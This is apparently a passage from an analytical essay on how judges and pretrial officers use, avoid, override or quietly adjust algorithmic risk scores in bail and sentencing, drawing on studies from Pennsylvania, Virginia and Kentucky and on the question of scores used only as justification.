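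About half of the judges objected that a formula ignored the defendant's humanity. Others worried about racial bias or thought that experienced judges didn't need a score. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Pruss considers these objections secondary. The better evidence for this is that four judges strongly supported other risk tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this one. Pruss's view also rests partly on the fact that judges tended to raise these objections later in the interviews, which is weak evidence because people don't always give their most important reason first.

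Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 17 per cent of them. Those who agreed were probably more interested in the tool than most judges, and some who declined said they did not know enough about it. The commission's analysis found no change in how often judges ordered presentence reports. The interviews and the analysis both indicate that the tool had little or no effect, and the interviews help explain why.

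Pruss also uses the case to argue that risk tools should be abolished because they cost a lot and have not shown benefits. Pennsylvania's experience only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The notice did not tell judges whether the risk was high or low, and it concerned a choice they considered settled. Kentucky's judges, who received a clear recommendation about release itself, changed their decisions substantially, at least at first.

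### Advice that changes before the judge sees it

Other judges and court staff have deliberately avoided risk tools. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes research by Angèle Christin in three American criminal courts and one French one. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools, and some distrusted those built by for-profit companies. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors." This objection is puzzling because scores draw heavily on a defendant's past behaviour, or at least on police and court records of it.

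Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared a criminal court with a police department. In both places, people were slow to use the new tools and obscured the data the tools relied on. Brayne and Christin attribute this to fears that the tools would devalue professional experience and help managers monitor staff. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while the lawyers and judges could ignore them without consequences, and some did.

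Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) found a clear example among the pretrial officers who prepare scores for judges. Riley interviewed 74 people and visited eight jurisdictions, focusing on Virginia's bail tool, which is separate from the state's sentencing worksheets. An officer interviews the defendant in jail and enters the answers into software that calculates a risk level. A grid then combines that level with the charge to recommend release or detention.

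Officers in one area suspected that jail staff avoided arranging risk assessment interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. Those defendants then had no score, and a judge might take the missing score as a sign that they had refused to cooperate.

The answers also depend on which officer records them. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. Another officer admitted going back to the questions about employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to "play with it and change it". The officer said this changed the recommendation in only a few cases.

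Virginia also allows officers to override the tool openly by entering their own recommendation with a short written reason. State guidelines limit overrides to 15 per cent of recommendations. Officers can avoid the limit by leaving the tool's recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report.

Officers gave Riley different reasons for intervening. One recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, although the tool predicts only missed court dates and new arrests. Others worried about blame. An officer who always recommended against bond for people charged with rape said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Another agency printed a disclaimer on its reports stating that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect its staff's opinions.

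Judges, like pretrial officers, may not want sole responsibility for releasing a defendant. A judge might follow a pretrial officer's recommendation to detain because it seems safer to have the agency's support, while the officer made the recommendation expecting the judge to take responsibility. The defendant could then stay in jail even though the tool recommended release and neither official had concluded that jail was necessary.

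These changes also complicate the counts of overrides. If the tool recommends release, the officer changes this to detention, and the judge detains the defendant, the judge has agreed with the officer but departed from the tool, so the case could be counted as an override or not. If the officer instead changed an answer about employment, a researcher would see only a detention recommendation that the judge followed. Bechtel and colleagues could tell the officers' recommendations from the tool's in their county because they knew that the local grid never recommended detention.

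Riley's interviews do not show how common these practices are. Central control can prevent some of them. Kentucky, for example, calculates its scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that requires no interview. But its officers can still steer a judge through the reports they write on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct.

### What a judge can and cannot notice

Judges can describe their habits, fears and the reasons they give in court. Counting presentence reports could not have revealed that some Pennsylvania judges did not know where to look for the tool's advice. But judges can't report effects they did not notice.

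Dane County's judge usually agreed with the PSA even without seeing it, and agreed somewhat more often when given the printout. The judge could truthfully have told an interviewer that the PSA usually confirmed what they already thought, although it had also changed some decisions. Green and Chen's online volunteers also seemed to give risk more weight when they saw a score, but they did not appear to notice the change.

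Judges may also have reasons to present themselves in a certain way. A judge who sees independence as the essence of the job may play down a score's influence, while one whose court promotes the tool may exaggerate it. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed said that judges dislike being told what to do, but did not see themselves that way. The judges who recommended the PSA for their less experienced colleagues made a similar exception for themselves.

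For the same reason, judges' attitudes toward scores are a poor guide to how much the scores influence them. Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia's judges were divided over risk assessment, but a score may still affect a judge who dislikes it, and a judge may praise scores without ever looking at them.

### A score used only as justification

One view is that when a judge makes a decision and then cites the score to defend it, the score affects only the explanation, because the decision would have been the same without it. The judge could usually cite something else instead, such as the criminal record. Judge Horne similarly claimed in *Loomis* that COMPAS had only reinforced his other findings.

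The opposite view is that judges consider whether they will be able to defend a decision. When a victim wants the defendant in jail, Judge Hall can point to a low score and set bond instead. Without the score, he might have given way. The score would then have changed what he was willing to do without changing his estimate of the risk. Albright similarly argues that recommendations in Kentucky gave judges "cover" for lenient decisions.

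Both views can be right, but about different cases. Two judges might release similar defendants over a victim's objections, each citing a low score. One would have released the defendant anyway, while the other would not have dared to without the score. Both could honestly tell an interviewer that they used the score as a justification, but it influenced only the second judge's decision.

Being able to cite a score as justification probably matters most to judges when a decision is hard to defend, which at a bail hearing usually means release. Kentucky's figures are consistent with this, since release without money bail rose even where the score added almost nothing to what judges already knew. A judge who wants to detain someone accused of a violent crime needs less support, so a high score cited in such a case may often have little effect on the decision.

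Even then, a defendant who wants to challenge the decision has to argue against the score as well as the judge's opinion, and may not be able to see how the tool produced the score.

Esthappan suggests studying courtroom transcripts to find out how scores affect decisions. Transcripts alone would have the same limitation as interviews, because a judge whose decision depended on the score and a judge who would have decided the same way without it would say the same thing in court. A randomised trial that also recorded judges' reasons would be more informative. If judges with the score cited it often but made the same decisions as judges without it, they were using it only as an explanation. If they released more people over victims' objections than judges without it did, having the score as a justification had influenced their decisions.
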